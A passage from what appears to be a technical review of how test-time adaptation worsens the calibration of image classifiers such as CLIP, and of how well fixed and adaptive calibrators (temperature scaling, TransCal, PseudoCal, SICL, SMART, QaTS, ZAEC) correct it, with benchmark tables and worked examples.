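The broadest evidence that adaptation harms calibration comes from CLIP. In *The Illusion of Progress?*, Sheng, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested 15 methods on 15 data sets because earlier papers had often copied their rivals' results instead of reproducing them under equal conditions. Eight methods are episodic (they adapt to a single image), and seven are online (they carry information from one image to the next). All used the same starting models and the same text prompt, "a photo of a" followed by the class name, and each kept its inventors' recommended settings.

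The calibration test used CLIP with a ResNet-50 as its image network and computed ECE with 20 bins. It covered 11 methods, including one in two versions. The table gives average accuracy and ECE for seven of the methods, on ten specialised data sets (of pets, cars, textures and so on) and on ImageNet with four of its variants. BoostAdapter and ECALP also use stored test images. ECALP links these images to the text prompts in a graph and passes labels along the links. C-TPT and DynaPrompt are related to TPT.

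| Method | Accuracy, specialised sets | ECE, specialised sets | Accuracy, ImageNet sets | ECE, ImageNet sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted CLIP | 55.8% | 5.7% | 44.2% | 6.1% |
| C-TPT | 57.4% | 6.6% | 46.2% | 12.0% |
| DynaPrompt | 56.7% | 7.4% | 46.2% | 12.3% |
| TDA | 58.1% | 9.2% | 45.8% | 11.5% |
| TPT | 57.8% | 11.3% | 47.2% | 16.4% |
| BoostAdapter | 58.6% | 17.3% | 48.1% | 25.0% |
| TPS | 56.9% | 21.2% | 47.0% | 36.5% |
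| ECALP | 59.4% | 32.2% | 46.1% | 53.0% |

Every method raised both averages. On the five individual ImageNet sets, ECE rose in 59 of 60 results, the exception being TDA on ImageNet-R, where it fell from 0.98% to 0.88%. Even C-TPT, whose loss includes a term meant to protect calibration, doubled the average ECE on these sets. Sheng and colleagues describe the deterioration under DMN as modest, but DMN more than tripled the average ECE on these sets, to 20.2%.

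ECALP had the best accuracy on the specialised sets and the worst calibration everywhere. On ImageNet-Sketch its ECE of 62.4% almost equalled its error rate of 62.7%, so its average confidence must have been close to 100%. Like TDA, it became overconfident without minimizing entropy.

Unadapted CLIP had an ECE between 1% and 3% on four of the five ImageNet sets, which left little room for improvement. This is only part of the explanation, because on ImageNet-A CLIP started with an ECE of 21.3% and every method still raised it, to between 26.8% and 75.8%. The best method raised accuracy on ImageNet-A by less than 9 points, whereas Tent raised it by 19 points on ImageNet-C. Adaptation improves the calibration of a poorly calibrated model only if it also corrects many predictions. Tent can repair normalization statistics that no longer fit the images, but the methods for CLIP may have no comparable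 fault to repair.

Jiang and colleagues obtained similar results with a different image network, ViT-B/16. They tested TPT, TPS, TDA, DPE and DLAE, which adjusts the logits. On four ImageNet variants, average ECE rose from 5.0% without adaptation to between 10.9% and 28.5%, depending on the method. On ImageNet itself and ten other data sets, it rose from 4.3% to between 7.5% and 24.3%. Average accuracy rose by only 1.3 to 6.9 points. TDA raised ECE less than TPT did, and TPT less than TPS, in both groups of data sets and in both studies.

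Although calibration got worse on average, 13 of the 75 combinations of method and data set in this study ended with a lower ECE than unadapted CLIP. Eight of the 13 were on Caltech101 and Oxford Pets, where CLIP was already right on 93% and 88% of the images. High accuracy limits overconfidence, because a model that is right 93% of the time can be overconfident by at most 7 points. All five methods made calibration worse on ImageNet-A and the texture data set DTD, where unadapted CLIP had its highest ECE (just over 8%).

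### Underconfident models

DPE corrected CLIP's underconfidence on Caltech101, but adaptation does not always correct underconfidence. Kim and colleagues tracked two networks as Tent adapted them to ImageNet images with heavy fog. Confidence stayed above accuracy for the whole stream in a ResNet-34 and below it in an EfficientNet-B0. Underconfidence can persist because accuracy may rise along with confidence. They plotted the difference between accuracy and confidence rather than ECE, and did not include the unadapted networks, so we cannot tell from this experiment whether Tent improved or worsened the EfficientNet's calibration.

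Other adapted models end up underconfident. CoTTA, a method for continual adaptation, had an accuracy of 64.2% on CIFAR-100-C and a mean confidence of 61.7%. PETAL, which adapts using a teacher model and a student model, had an accuracy of 62.3% and a mean confidence of 58.2%. Their ECEs, 5.3% and 5.8%, were lower than Tent's 7.8% in the same comparison, but their errors were mostly underconfidence, whereas Tent was overconfident. In a hospital that sends low-confidence cases to a doctor, an underconfident model would send too many and an overconfident one too few.

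### What ECE leaves out

A method can lower ECE by making the model worse, as one of Kim and colleagues' experiments shows. They add small random changes to the network's last layer and measure how much the resulting predictions disagree, a quantity called mutual information. Their full method uses mutual information to choose which images to give weight. As a control, they trained the ResNet-34 only to minimize the disagreement between predictions.

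This gave the lowest ECE of all the variants tested, 3.7%, compared with 6.4% for Tent. It also gave the lowest accuracy of any adapted variant (29.8%, against 34.2% for Tent) and the worst NLL (3.82, against 3.46). Its ECE was low because mean confidence fell to 30.9%, close to its accuracy, so someone choosing between the two on ECE alone would pick the weaker model.

ECE can also rise while the predictions get better. In the same paper, a deep ensemble, which averages the predictions of several separately trained networks, raised the unadapted ResNet-50's accuracy from 20.8% to 25.3% and lowered its NLL from 4.65 to 4.17. But averaging also lowered its confidence to 18.7%, and ECE rose from 5.8% to 7.5%. The doubled entropy loss also improved NLL, from 3.46 to 3.29, while ECE rose. NLL reflects the additional correct predictions, whereas ECE measures only the mismatch between confidence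 and accuracy. Neither score alone settles whether a model is worse calibrated. A hospital that uses confidence to decide which scans a doctor should check will care about the mismatch even if NLL has improved.

Two sets of predictions can have the same ECE but be miscalibrated in different ways. Nam and colleagues ran an unadapted model on the 15 CIFAR-10-C corruptions and compared its first 1,000 predictions with its last 1,000. Both sets had an ECE of about 20%, but their reliability diagrams looked very different.

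The same paper also reports Tent's ECE separately for correct and incorrect predictions. Both values rose with the severity of the corruption. Since accuracy is 100% for correct predictions and zero for incorrect ones, these increases mean that the model became less confident when it was right and more confident when it was wrong. An ECE over all predictions can understate this, because the two changes partly cancel in each bin's average confidence.

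Sheng and colleagues removed half of the classes from CLIP's list and checked whether images from the missing classes got lower confidence than the rest. Their score is the probability that a random image from a listed class gets higher confidence than a random image from a missing one, so 50% is chance. Unadapted CLIP scored 66.2%, and the seven episodic methods scored between 62.1% and 65.6%. Adaptation therefore made confidence slightly worse at separating the two groups of images, as well as inflating it.

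ECE values from different papers are not directly comparable. Kim and colleagues use ten bins, compute ECE over all the images of a corruption, and then average over corruptions. Nam and colleagues' formula computes ECE for each batch and averages over batches, which raises the result because chance errors in different batches do not cancel. If a perfectly calibrated model makes every prediction at 80% confidence, its accuracy in a batch of 64 images will miss 80% by about 4 points on average by chance, so its average ECE is about 4%. If its predictions were spread over four bins of 16 images at similar confidence, the figure would be about 8%. A difference of a few points between two papers may therefore come from how they compute ECE, so only comparisons within one set-up are safe.

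### Language models that learn from their own answers

Language models can also be trained at test time without labels, by rewarding them for confidence in their answers or for agreeing with the majority of several answers they generated to the same question. Few studies have measured calibration before and after either kind of training. The study of Qwen2.5-VL-3B described earlier is not one of them, because it did not train the model by entropy minimization.

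There is reason to expect that training on a majority vote makes a model overconfident. Suppose that, on a certain kind of question, a model gives its most common answer in 60% of attempts and one alternative in the other 40%, and that the most common answer is right on 60% of these questions and the alternative on the rest. The share of attempts that give an answer is then a calibrated confidence in that answer. A single attempt is right 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4).

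Training on the majority vote always rewards the model's most common answer to a question. If the model comes to give that answer every time, a single attempt is right 60% of the time, 8 points more than before. The majority answer is still right 60% of the time, but agreement is now 100%, so confidence measured by agreement is 40 points too high. The example leaves out that actual training also changes how a model answers other questions and might correct some wrong majority answers.

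A proper test would also have to define confidence. It could be the probability of the words in the answer, the agreement between attempts, or a percentage the model gives when asked. Training might change one of these without changing the others, so an ECE for one would not show how well calibrated the others are.

### The comparisons side by side

In the table, the change in ECE runs from the baseline in the second column to the adapted model in the third.

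| Setting | Baseline | Update strength | Change in ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet-C (Kim and colleagues) | Unadapted, overconfident by 15 points | Tent, restored after each corruption | Fell, 15.4% to 4.8% |
| ResNeXt, CIFAR-100-C (Kim and colleagues) | Unadapted, overconfident by 21 points | Tent, restored after each corruption | Fell, 21.1% to 6.9% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet-Sketch (Kim and colleagues) | Unadapted, overconfident by 22 points | Tent | Fell, 22.4% to 16.9% |
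| ResNet-34, ImageNet-C (Kim and colleagues) | Ordinary Tent | Tent with doubled entropy loss | Rose, 6.4% to 7.3% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet-C (Kim and colleagues) | Tent with time limits | Tent on every batch | Rose, 5.7% to 9.4% |
| CIFAR-10-C, one type of noise (Nam and colleagues) | Start of a Tent run | End of the same run | Rose, about threefold |
| CLIP with ResNet-50, 15 data sets (Sheng and colleagues) | Unadapted, average ECE about 6% | 11 methods at recommended settings | Rose, to averages of 6.6% to 53.0% |
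| CLIP with ViT-B/16, 15 data sets (Jiang and colleagues) | Unadapted, average ECE 4% to 5% | Five methods at original settings | Rose, to averages of 7.5% to 28.5% |
| CLIP with ViT-B/16, Caltech101 (Jiang and colleagues) | Unadapted, underconfident | DPE | Fell, 5.1% to 1.7% |

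## Why do calibrators fitted before deployment stop working?

The comparisons so far concern uncorrected confidence. Before release, an engineer would normally fit a temperature on labelled data, expecting it to remove most of the miscalibration. That temperature is fitted to one model and one kind of data, so it may stop working if either changes after release.

### Two assumptions behind one temperature

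Take a two-class classifier whose predictions all have roughly the same margin m, the logit of the predicted class minus the other logit. Dividing the logits by T gives a confidence of 1 / (1 + e^(−m/T)). If a share a of the predictions is correct, confidence equals accuracy at

T = m / ln(a / (1 − a))

This value also gives the lowest NLL. The table shows such a classifier at three stages, with a temperature of 2 fitted on source data (the labelled data from before deployment).

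| Stage | Margin | Accuracy | Confidence at T = 2 | Overconfidence (points) | Correct T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source data, source model | 4 | 88% | 88% | 0 | 2.0 |
| Shifted data, source model | 3 | 70% | 82% | 12 | 3.5 |
| Shifted data, adapted model | 6 | 78% | 95% | 17 | 4.7 |

On source data, the temperature lowers a raw confidence of 98% to 88%, which matches the accuracy. When the same model is given foggy data, its margin shrinks and its confidence drops by 6 points, but its accuracy drops by 18 points.

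When the model then adapts, its accuracy recovers by 8 points, but the margin doubles and corrected confidence rises by 13 points. The model's confidence is now further from its accuracy than it was before adaptation.

Suppose the engineer had collected labelled data in the fog and refitted the temperature to 3.5 before adaptation began. The adapted model's confidence would then be 85%, still 7 points too high. A temperature that suits the new data can therefore fail because adaptation changes the model after the temperature is fitted.

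These numbers are only illustrative, and adaptation can also improve calibration at the old temperature. If adaptation had raised accuracy to 82% and left the margin at 3, the old temperature of 2 would have been right again. Tent's large accuracy gains on ImageNet-C similarly narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy.

### What each calibrator assumes

An operator can read the margin from the model at any time, but needs labels to measure accuracy. Static calibrators differ mainly in their source of information about accuracy.

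A temperature fitted on labelled source data is correct only if predictions with a given margin are right as often in deployment as they were on that data.

TransCal tries to correct for changed data by weighting each labelled source example by how common such inputs are in deployment, divided by how common they are in the source data. Suppose the calibration set has 900 clear images and 100 foggy ones, but half the images in deployment are foggy. Each foggy image then gets a weight of 5 and each clear one 0.56, so the 100 foggy images count as much as the 900 clear ones. A few errors among the foggy images can therefore shift the fitted temperature considerably.

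Weighting of this kind assumes that only the inputs have changed (covariate shift). It also needs source examples that resemble the new data. If the calibration set contains no foggy images, reweighting it cannot make up for their absence. For an adapting model, the engineer would also have to keep the labelled images and pass them through the network again after every update, because each update changes the logits. Even then, Tent normalizes with statistics from the current batch, and a batch of source images produces different statistics from a batch of foggy ones.

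PseudoCal needs no source data. It fits the temperature on artificial examples made with Mixup, which blends two images and their labels. Test images have no labels, so PseudoCal uses the model's own predictions instead. The method assumes that the model is wrong about blends roughly as often, and as confidently, as it is about real images. This assumption would fail if the model collapsed. A model that labels every image "pedestrian" also labels every blend "pedestrian", so the artificial data would contain no errors. PseudoCal could refit its temperature as the stream proceeds, but Nam and colleagues object that this requires extra training during adaptation.

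Monte Carlo dropout passes each input through the network many times, switching off units at random each time, and averages the probabilities. Disagreement between the passes lowers the average confidence, so the method assumes that the passes disagree more where the model is more likely to be wrong. Because it uses the current model, it does not go out of date as a fitted temperature does. But the share of units switched off is a fixed setting, and it affects how far confidence falls. An adapted network that has thoroughly learned to label cyclists in fog as pedestrians may also do so in nearly every pass, leaving little disagreement to lower its confidence.

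A deep ensemble relies on its separately trained networks making different mistakes. Each network would need its own adaptation, which multiplies the computation, and all of them would learn from the same data stream. Nam and colleagues consider deep ensembles impractical for test-time adaptation.

### Shifted data and an unchanged model

Distribution shift alone can make a temperature fixed before deployment stop working. According to *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026), Ovadia and colleagues showed in 2019 that temperature scaling works on data similar to the data it was fitted on but often fails under even moderate shift.

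They found the same failure in their own study of satellite and aerial image classification. They tested 16 frozen encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers, each with a simple linear classifier on top. Eight encoders had learned from satellite or aerial imagery, seven had learned from ordinary photographs, and one was a random baseline. They fitted one temperature per model on 400 clean labelled images, then simulated cloud, sensor noise and motion blur at five severities.

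Under medium-severity cloud, average accuracy fell from 84% to 34%, and temperature scaling did not reduce ECE. ECE was 40.0% without scaling and 40.3% with it for encoders pre-trained on satellite or aerial imagery, and 24.1% and 25.1% for general-purpose encoders. The temperatures were fitted on images without clouds, which contain no information about how a model behaves under cloud. On clean images, ECE had averaged under 4% in both groups, so there was little to correct and the fitted temperatures were probably close to 1.

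Lehmann and colleagues hypothesize that confidence stayed high partly because some encoders hardly reacted to the corruption. The satellite and aerial encoders produced more similar representations for clean and corrupted images than the general-purpose encoders did, with a similarity score of about 0.82 against 0.61, where 1 means the arrangement of the representations was unchanged. Their confidence also depended less on how far an image's representation had moved. In terms of the two-class example, accuracy dropped without the margin shrinking to match. However, the evidence is correlational, and one encoder, Panopticon, also hardly reacted to the corruption but was the least overconfident of all.

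Two alternatives to temperature scaling brought partial relief:

- An ensemble of five linear classifiers reduced ECE somewhat under medium cloud. For one encoder, Prithvi-v2-300, it lowered ECE by 2.6 points at medium severity but raised it by 2.7 points at the highest. All five classifiers used the same frozen encoder, so this is a weaker test of ensembling than one with separately trained networks.
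- A Gaussian-process classifier, which models uncertainty about its own decision function, roughly halved ECE under severe cloud. On clean images, however, it raised ECE from about 3.6% to 10.8%.

Calibration on clean data was also a poor basis for choosing an encoder. The encoders' ECE ranking on clean images had a correlation of only 0.07 (1 would mean the same order) with their ranking under medium cloud.

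Corruption also made confidence less useful for identifying errors, which a better temperature would not have fixed. Lehmann and colleagues checked whether accuracy improved when a model left out its least confident 10% of predictions. The improvement shrank towards zero as the corruption grew more severe, and for a few encoders accuracy fell slightly. Raising the temperature lowers all the confidences but hardly changes which predictions rank lowest, so a system that sends doubtful images to a person would still send the wrong ones.

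Their corruptions were simulated. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) studied natural and medical shifts. They trained 420 models for eight tasks and tested them on images including mammograms from different scanners, tissue slides with different staining, chest X-rays from a different patient population and wildlife photographs from new locations.

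For a single model, the most effective measure was adding a few images unrelated to the task to the calibration set. The researchers used photographs of textures, about a tenth as many as the ordinary calibration images. This improved calibration under shift on every data set, including the medical ones, whose images look nothing like the texture photographs. With these extra images, ordinary temperature scaling did at least as well as a more elaborate method designed for shift. Once the researchers took the extra images into account, they found no significant differences between the calibrators.

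A likely explanation is that a texture belongs to none of the model's classes, so a confident prediction on it counts as an error and pushes the fitted temperature up. The higher temperature improves calibration on shifted data but worsens it on source data. In the two-class example, a temperature of 2.6 would leave the model 6 points underconfident on source data and 6 points overconfident in fog. Roschewitz and colleagues found this kind of trade-off on several data sets. A higher temperature chosen in advance also stays fixed when the model later adapts. At T = 2.6, the adapted model in the example would be 91% confident but 78% accurate.

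Classifiers that started from foundation models, which are networks pre-trained on large general datasets, were better calibrated on both source and shifted data than classifiers trained from scratch. Ensembles of three models were better calibrated than single models, and calibrating each member before averaging gave the best results under shift. Adding the unrelated images often made their calibration worse. Averaging usually lowers confidence already, so the extra images may push it too low.

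Without post-hoc calibration, which corrects a model's confidence after training, combining label smoothing with entropy regularization gave the best calibration under shift. Label smoothing slightly softens the training labels, and entropy regularization rewards spread-out predictions. The combination halved ECE on two sets of photographs. Tent does the opposite of entropy regularization during use, making predictions less spread out. After post-hoc calibration, however, no training loss was consistently better than the standard one.

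None of these models adapted during use, so the two studies show only how changed data affect a calibrator. In Nam and colleagues' run with an unadapted model, ECE was similar early and late in the stream, though it fluctuated substantially in between as the corruption changed. The early and late reliability diagrams differed, so the right correction can change within a stream without any lasting change in ECE.

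The right temperature can change even when expected calibration error (ECE) doesn't. Suppose a two-class model has 95% confidence and 75% accuracy early in the stream, and 75% confidence and 55% accuracy later. ECE is 20% both times, but correcting the early predictions takes a temperature of 2.7, and correcting the later ones takes 5.5. An operator who watched only ECE would see no reason to change the temperature.

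### Fixed calibrators on adapting models

Few experiments break both assumptions at once. The most extensive is the benchmark by Nam and colleagues. They tested five adaptation methods (Tent, EATA, SAR, RoTTA and SoTTA) on two ResNets, and two of these methods on a vision transformer (ViT), for 12 combinations per data set. SoTTA is meant for streams that also contain irrelevant images.

Each steady stream contained a single corruption in well-mixed data, while the changing streams contained bursts of different corruptions, varying in length. All corruptions were at the highest severity. The Monte Carlo dropout baseline used 20 passes with 30% of the units switched off. SICL, the researchers' own method, derives confidence from how often a prediction stays the same when the image style changes. The table shows ECE in per cent, averaged over the 12 combinations.

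| Calibrator | CIFAR-10-C, steady | CIFAR-10-C, changing | CIFAR-100-C, steady | CIFAR-100-C, changing | ImageNet-C, steady | ImageNet-C, changing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source-fitted temperature | 21.9 | 18.3 | 13.8 | 44.4 | 17.4 | 15.4 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 13.8 | 15.9 | 12.8 | 12.4 | 16.7 | 14.9 |
| TransCal | 44.8 | 48.1 | 22.6 | 37.3 | 19.6 | 18.6 |
| PseudoCal | 13.9 | 15.4 | 13.5 | 19.5 | 14.8 | 10.9 |
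| SICL | 7.7 | 7.1 | 6.8 | 5.5 | 10.7 | 8.4 |

The source-fitted temperature left a large error in every column. The table has no row for adapted models without a calibrator, so it is uncertain how much the temperature helped. The batchwise ECE that Nam and colleagues use also adds several points to the measured error, even for a well-calibrated model.

On CIFAR-100-C, calibration error with the source-fitted temperature was more than three times as high on changing streams. The increase came entirely from the ResNets. Averaged over their ten combinations, ECE rose from 13.5% to 51.6%, while accuracy fell only from 46.4% to 44.8%. That ECE is close to the error rate of 55.2%, which suggests that the models gave almost full confidence to nearly every prediction even after the temperature correction. For the ViT, ECE fell from 17.7% to 8.6%, although accuracy dropped from 51% to 28%.

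With SAR on a ResNet-50, ECE rose from 7.0% to 46.6% while accuracy fell only from 54.2% to 50.6%, and the published figures do not establish why. A source-fitted temperature does not depend on the stream, so the adapted network's raw confidence would have had to rise steeply, which sharpening could cause. Yet the ECE of Monte Carlo dropout for the same combination rose only from 8.7% to 9.5%. Averaging over random passes may have hidden the sharpening, or the two runs may have differed in some other way.

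On the other two data sets, a source-fitted temperature had a lower average ECE on changing streams than on steady ones, by 3.6 points on CIFAR-10-C and 2 points on ImageNet-C.

The ImageNet-C table may also contain an error, with figures from one stream repeated in both halves. In the December 2025 version of the paper, which the computer vision conference WACV accepted for 2026, ten of the 12 ECE values for the source-fitted temperature are the same on steady and changing streams to one decimal place, although the accuracies differ in all 12 cases. With Tent on a ResNet-101, for instance, accuracy is 40.0% on steady streams and 33.8% on changing ones, but ECE is 20.7% on both. For TransCal, seven of the 12 ECE values match. So many matches are very unlikely to occur by chance.

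Another irregularity is that, on steady streams, PseudoCal and SICL each have the same ViT entries for CIFAR-10-C as for CIFAR-100-C. The paper also gives TransCal's average on steady CIFAR-100-C streams as 22.6%, but the 12 entries average 25.3%.

The ImageNet-C figures therefore cannot show whether changing streams are harder than steady ones for a source-fitted temperature. Of the other two data sets, changing streams were much harder on one and slightly easier on the other. The benchmark supports the claim that a source-fitted temperature leaves adapting models badly calibrated, but only the ResNet results on CIFAR-100-C support the further claim that changing conditions make this worse.

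TransCal failed in the opposite direction on CIFAR-10-C. With SAR on a ResNet-50, accuracy was 77.5% and ECE was 56.9%. Overconfidence cannot explain this, because it can't push ECE above the error rate, which was 22.5%. Average confidence must have been near 21%, not far above the 10% minimum for ten classes. The weighting evidently made the temperature much too high. This fits the method's limits, since the source models were trained on clean images and the stream was heavily corrupted.

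On the steady CIFAR-10-C streams, calibration error depended heavily on the type of corruption. Under Tent, the source-fitted temperature left an ECE of 9.0% on images with altered brightness and 32.0% on images with glass blur. TransCal ranged from 4.2% on heavily compressed images to 34.6% on images with altered contrast. PseudoCal, which learns from the test data, varied less, from 3.4% to 14.7%. A calibrator can therefore look good or bad depending on the corruption used to test it.

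Nam and colleagues report that SICL lowers ECE by 13 points on average compared with conventional calibrators. This figure compares SICL with the mean of the four conventional calibrators, and TransCal's very high errors raise that mean. Compared with the best of the four in each column, SICL's ECE is about 6 points lower on average. The researchers also chose each calibrator's settings, including SICL's, on Gaussian noise, which is one of the corruptions in the test, and an operator without labels could not do this.

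### Temperatures that depend on the input

Some researchers attribute this weakness to using one temperature for every input. A temperature that depended on the individual prediction might adjust when the data change. Two methods from 2026 try this using very simple signals.

SMART, which Guo, Tao and colleagues (2026) propose in *Sample Margin-Aware Recalibration of Temperature Scaling*, uses the margin between the two largest logits. The margin limits which temperatures can produce a given confidence p. With K classes and S = 1/p − 1, and for p above one half, the temperature must lie between

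m / ln((K − 1)/S) and m / ln(1/S)

The temperature is at the lower limit if all the other classes have the same logit as the runner-up, and it approaches the upper limit as their logits fall far below the runner-up's. With ten classes, a margin of 4 and a target confidence of 80%, the temperature must be between 1.1 and 2.9. The largest logit alone would give no such limits. With two classes, the limits coincide and give the formula from the three-stage example.

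The formula still needs a target confidence, which SMART learns from labelled data. It fits a small function that maps margin to temperature on a held-out set, and according to the paper, as few as 50 examples can be enough. The researchers also found that NLL is a risky objective for training this function. When they used it for an ImageNet model, NLL kept falling for 80 passes through the data, but ECE started to rise after the 30th and ended 8% higher than it was then. They therefore used a smoothed version of the calibration error instead.

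In the earlier example, suppose that predictions on source data are right 80% of the time at a margin of 3 and 96% of the time at a margin of 6. A perfectly fitted function outputs these values as confidences. In fog, it changes the unadapted model's confidence from 82% to 80%, while accuracy is 70%. After adaptation, it changes the confidence from 95% to 96%, while accuracy is 78%. The function assigns high confidence to large margins because they indicated easy images in the source data, but after adaptation a large margin may just be a product of sharpening.

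QaTS is the method of Chakraborty, Fillioux and colleagues (2026), in *Quantile-Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration*. It sets the temperature by the rank of a prediction's confidence:

T = a (1 − q) + b

Here q is the share of calibration examples whose confidence is no higher than that of the new prediction, and a and b are positive numbers fitted on labelled data. Predictions with lower q get higher temperatures. With a = b = 1, the temperature is 1.9 at the 10th percentile and 1.1 at the 90th.

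Chakraborty and colleagues argue that shifts in the inputs often change the scale of confidences but largely preserve their order, so a correction based on rank should stay valid. However, the method computes q by comparing each confidence with those in the calibration set. If adaptation raises every confidence, every prediction ranks higher and receives a lower temperature. Suppose 70% confidence is the median of the calibration set and 90% is its 80th percentile. If adaptation raises a prediction's confidence from 70% to 90%, its temperature drops from 1.5 to 1.2, when it needs a higher one.

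If an engineer instead computes the ranks within the stream, the correction depends only on rank, so sharpening that preserves the order leaves every temperature unchanged even when the temperatures need to change. For example, if adaptation doubles all the margins without changing accuracy, every temperature has to double as well.

A calibrator can also fail when the order of confidences stays the same but the accuracy at each rank changes. In Lehmann and colleagues' experiments with clouds, the lowest-ranking predictions eventually became no more likely to be wrong than the others. Chakraborty and colleagues themselves found that the largest gaps between confidence and accuracy were at the lowest ranks when classes were balanced, but at the middle ranks when a few classes dominated the data. A temperature that falls linearly with rank cannot give the middle ranks the largest correction.

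Both methods can still help with a fixed model whose errors cluster at certain margins or ranks, where a single temperature is too coarse. Their papers report better calibration than earlier post-hoc methods, including on shifted data. But SMART belongs to a family of methods that, in the words of Guo, Tao and colleagues, "keep the classifier fixed", and QaTS starts from a pre-trained model and a labelled calibration set. The test conditions the papers list include imbalanced classes and shifted images, but not a model that adapts during use.

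## Can confidence be corrected after adaptation without labels?

A static calibrator uses a fixed relation between confidence and accuracy, but adaptation changes how the two are actually related. Several newer methods instead recompute confidence during deployment, using the current model and the incoming images. Most of them change only the confidence, not the adapted model or its predicted class. Because the stream has no labels, these methods must assume a link between what they can observe and accuracy.

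### Style invariance

SICL, the method that Nam and colleagues propose, distinguishes an image's content, which determines its class, from its style, such as lighting or colour, which does not. If the model has recognised the content, a change of style should not change its prediction. SICL makes many style variants of each image and counts how often the prediction stays the same. It makes them inside the network instead of editing the image:

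1. The image passes through the first layer. SICL computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each channel over the image.
2. It adds random noise to both values, giving μ′ and σ′, and rebuilds the features as f′ = σ′ × (f − μ)/σ + μ′. This shifts and stretches each channel but keeps the pattern within it.
3. The rebuilt features pass through the rest of the network. SICL repeats this 20 times and records the share of variants that keep the original prediction.
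4. It then does the reverse 20 times, keeping μ and σ but adding noise to the pattern (f − μ)/σ, and again records the share that keep the prediction.
5. The confidence is the share that survives the style changes, multiplied by one minus the share that survives the content changes.

Suppose the model predicts "pedestrian" and makes the same prediction on 18 of the 20 style variants and 4 of the 20 content variants. The confidence is 0.9 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.72.

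The second factor lowers confidence when a model has collapsed. A model that labels everything "pedestrian" keeps its prediction under any change of style, so the first factor alone would give it 100% confidence. It also keeps the prediction when noise destroys the content, so the second factor is zero. For the collapsed ten-class model described earlier, the second factor shrinks the gap between confidence and accuracy from 90 points to 10. Nam and colleagues found that it lowered ECE for every adaptation method they tried. The reduction was smallest for SAR and SoTTA, whose updates already limit collapse.

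The formula does not guarantee that 72% of predictions with 72% confidence are correct. For an easy photograph of a car, the model's prediction might stay the same under all 20 style changes and 10 of the 20 content changes. The confidence would then be 50%, although the model may almost never be wrong about such images. Stronger content noise would raise the confidence and weaker noise would lower it, so calibration depends partly on the noise level. SICL also gives a confidence only for the predicted class. NLL needs the probability of the true class, so it is undefined for wrong predictions unless the user adds a rule for dividing the remaining probability among the other classes.

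The size of the style noise depends on how much the channel means vary between images in the current batch. If a car's camera delivers nearly identical frames, the noise shrinks, more variants agree, and confidence rises even though the model has not improved. The changing streams in the benchmark grouped images by corruption, not by subject, so they did not test this case.

### Do style and content separate?

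To test their assumption, Nam and colleagues averaged 20 predictions with noise in either the content or the style. The calibration error was more than four times as high with noise in the content. They also altered the features after different blocks of the network's layers. ECE hardly changed when they did this after the first, second or third block, but rose sharply after the fourth. This fits the assumption, because deeper layers encode more of the content.

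They also compared the style variants with variants produced by Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random units. For each image, they measured how far its embedding lay from the centre of its class, and how much this distance changed on average across the variants. The distance changed much less for style variants under every corruption. But this measure reflects only distance, so a variant could move to the other side of the class centre, towards a different class, and still count as unchanged.

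All of these checks use the CIFAR corruptions, which do not alter the correct label, so the test almost guarantees that style can be separated from content. The separation is less reliable when the class depends on appearance. In photographs of textures, or in stained tissue slides, a channel's average response may help distinguish the classes, so a "style" change could alter the content. A model can also make the same mistake in every style. If it has learned to label cyclists in fog as pedestrians, and that label stays the same under all the style changes but few of the content changes, SICL assigns the error high confidence.

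### The cost of the extra passes

With 20 variants of each kind, every image needs 40 extra passes through all layers after the first. Nam and colleagues give no run times. SICL needs no backward pass, which saves memory, but the extra passes could still make it too slow for a system that must answer within milliseconds.

Using fewer variants takes less compute but gives a less precise estimate. If the true survival rate under style changes is 90%, the standard error is about 7 percentage points with 20 variants and about 13 with 5. Five variants were still enough to keep average ECE below 10% on CIFAR-100-C, because these errors partly cancel over many images, but they don't cancel in a decision about a single image.

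The corrected confidence can also improve the adaptation. SoTTA learns only from images on which the model is confident, to ignore irrelevant ones. When Nam and colleagues used SICL's confidence for this filter on a stream of CIFAR-10-C images mixed with handwritten digits, average accuracy rose from 75.4% to 76.4%.

### Restoring the original model's uncertainty

Jiang and colleagues use the unadapted model as the reference. Their method, zero-shot-anchored entropy calibration (ZAEC), is for vision-language models such as CLIP, which can classify images "zero-shot", without training on the task. For each image, ZAEC compares the entropy of the adapted prediction with the entropy H₀ of the unadapted model's prediction. If adaptation has lowered the entropy, ZAEC raises it back to H₀. Otherwise it changes nothing. With adapted logits z, the rule is:

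- T = 1 if H(softmax(z)) ≥ H₀
- otherwise, T is the smallest temperature above 1 for which H(softmax(z/T)) = H₀

Only one temperature can satisfy the second line, because entropy always rises with T unless all logits are equal. The derivative of the entropy with respect to T is the variance of the logits under the current probabilities, divided by T³, which is positive whenever the logits differ. Bisection can find this temperature by repeatedly halving an interval that contains it. Like any temperature, it leaves the ranking of the classes unchanged, so the predicted class and the accuracy stay the same.

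Suppose the unadapted model gives pedestrian, cyclist and car the logits 2, 1 and 0, with an entropy of 0.83 and 66.5% confidence in "pedestrian". After adaptation the logits are 1, 4 and 0, so the model predicts "cyclist" with 93.6% confidence. A temperature of about 2.3 restores the entropy to 0.83 and lowers the confidence in "cyclist" to 69%. ZAEC thus keeps the new prediction but with roughly the old uncertainty, whether that prediction corrects an error or introduces one.

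Jiang and colleagues tested ZAEC with five adaptation methods on CLIP with a ViT-B/16 image network. They compared it with a temperature fitted on source data and with SaLS, which rescales the adapted logits so that the difference between the largest and the smallest matches the unadapted model's. The table gives average ECE in per cent. The unadapted model averages 5.0% on the four ImageNet variants and 4.3% on ImageNet and ten other data sets.

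| Adaptation method | Data sets | Uncorrected | SaLS | Source-fitted temperature | ZAEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPT | ImageNet variants | 12.1 | 10.0 | 6.7 | 5.6 |
| TPS | ImageNet variants | 28.5 | 25.1 | 14.1 | 8.2 |
| TDA | ImageNet variants | 10.9 | 9.3 | 7.1 | 5.6 |
| DPE | ImageNet variants | 22.4 | 18.1 | 10.8 | 6.7 |
| DLAE | ImageNet variants | 21.5 | 16.7 | 10.3 | 6.7 |
| TPT | ImageNet and ten others | 9.3 | 7.6 | 6.3 | 4.7 |
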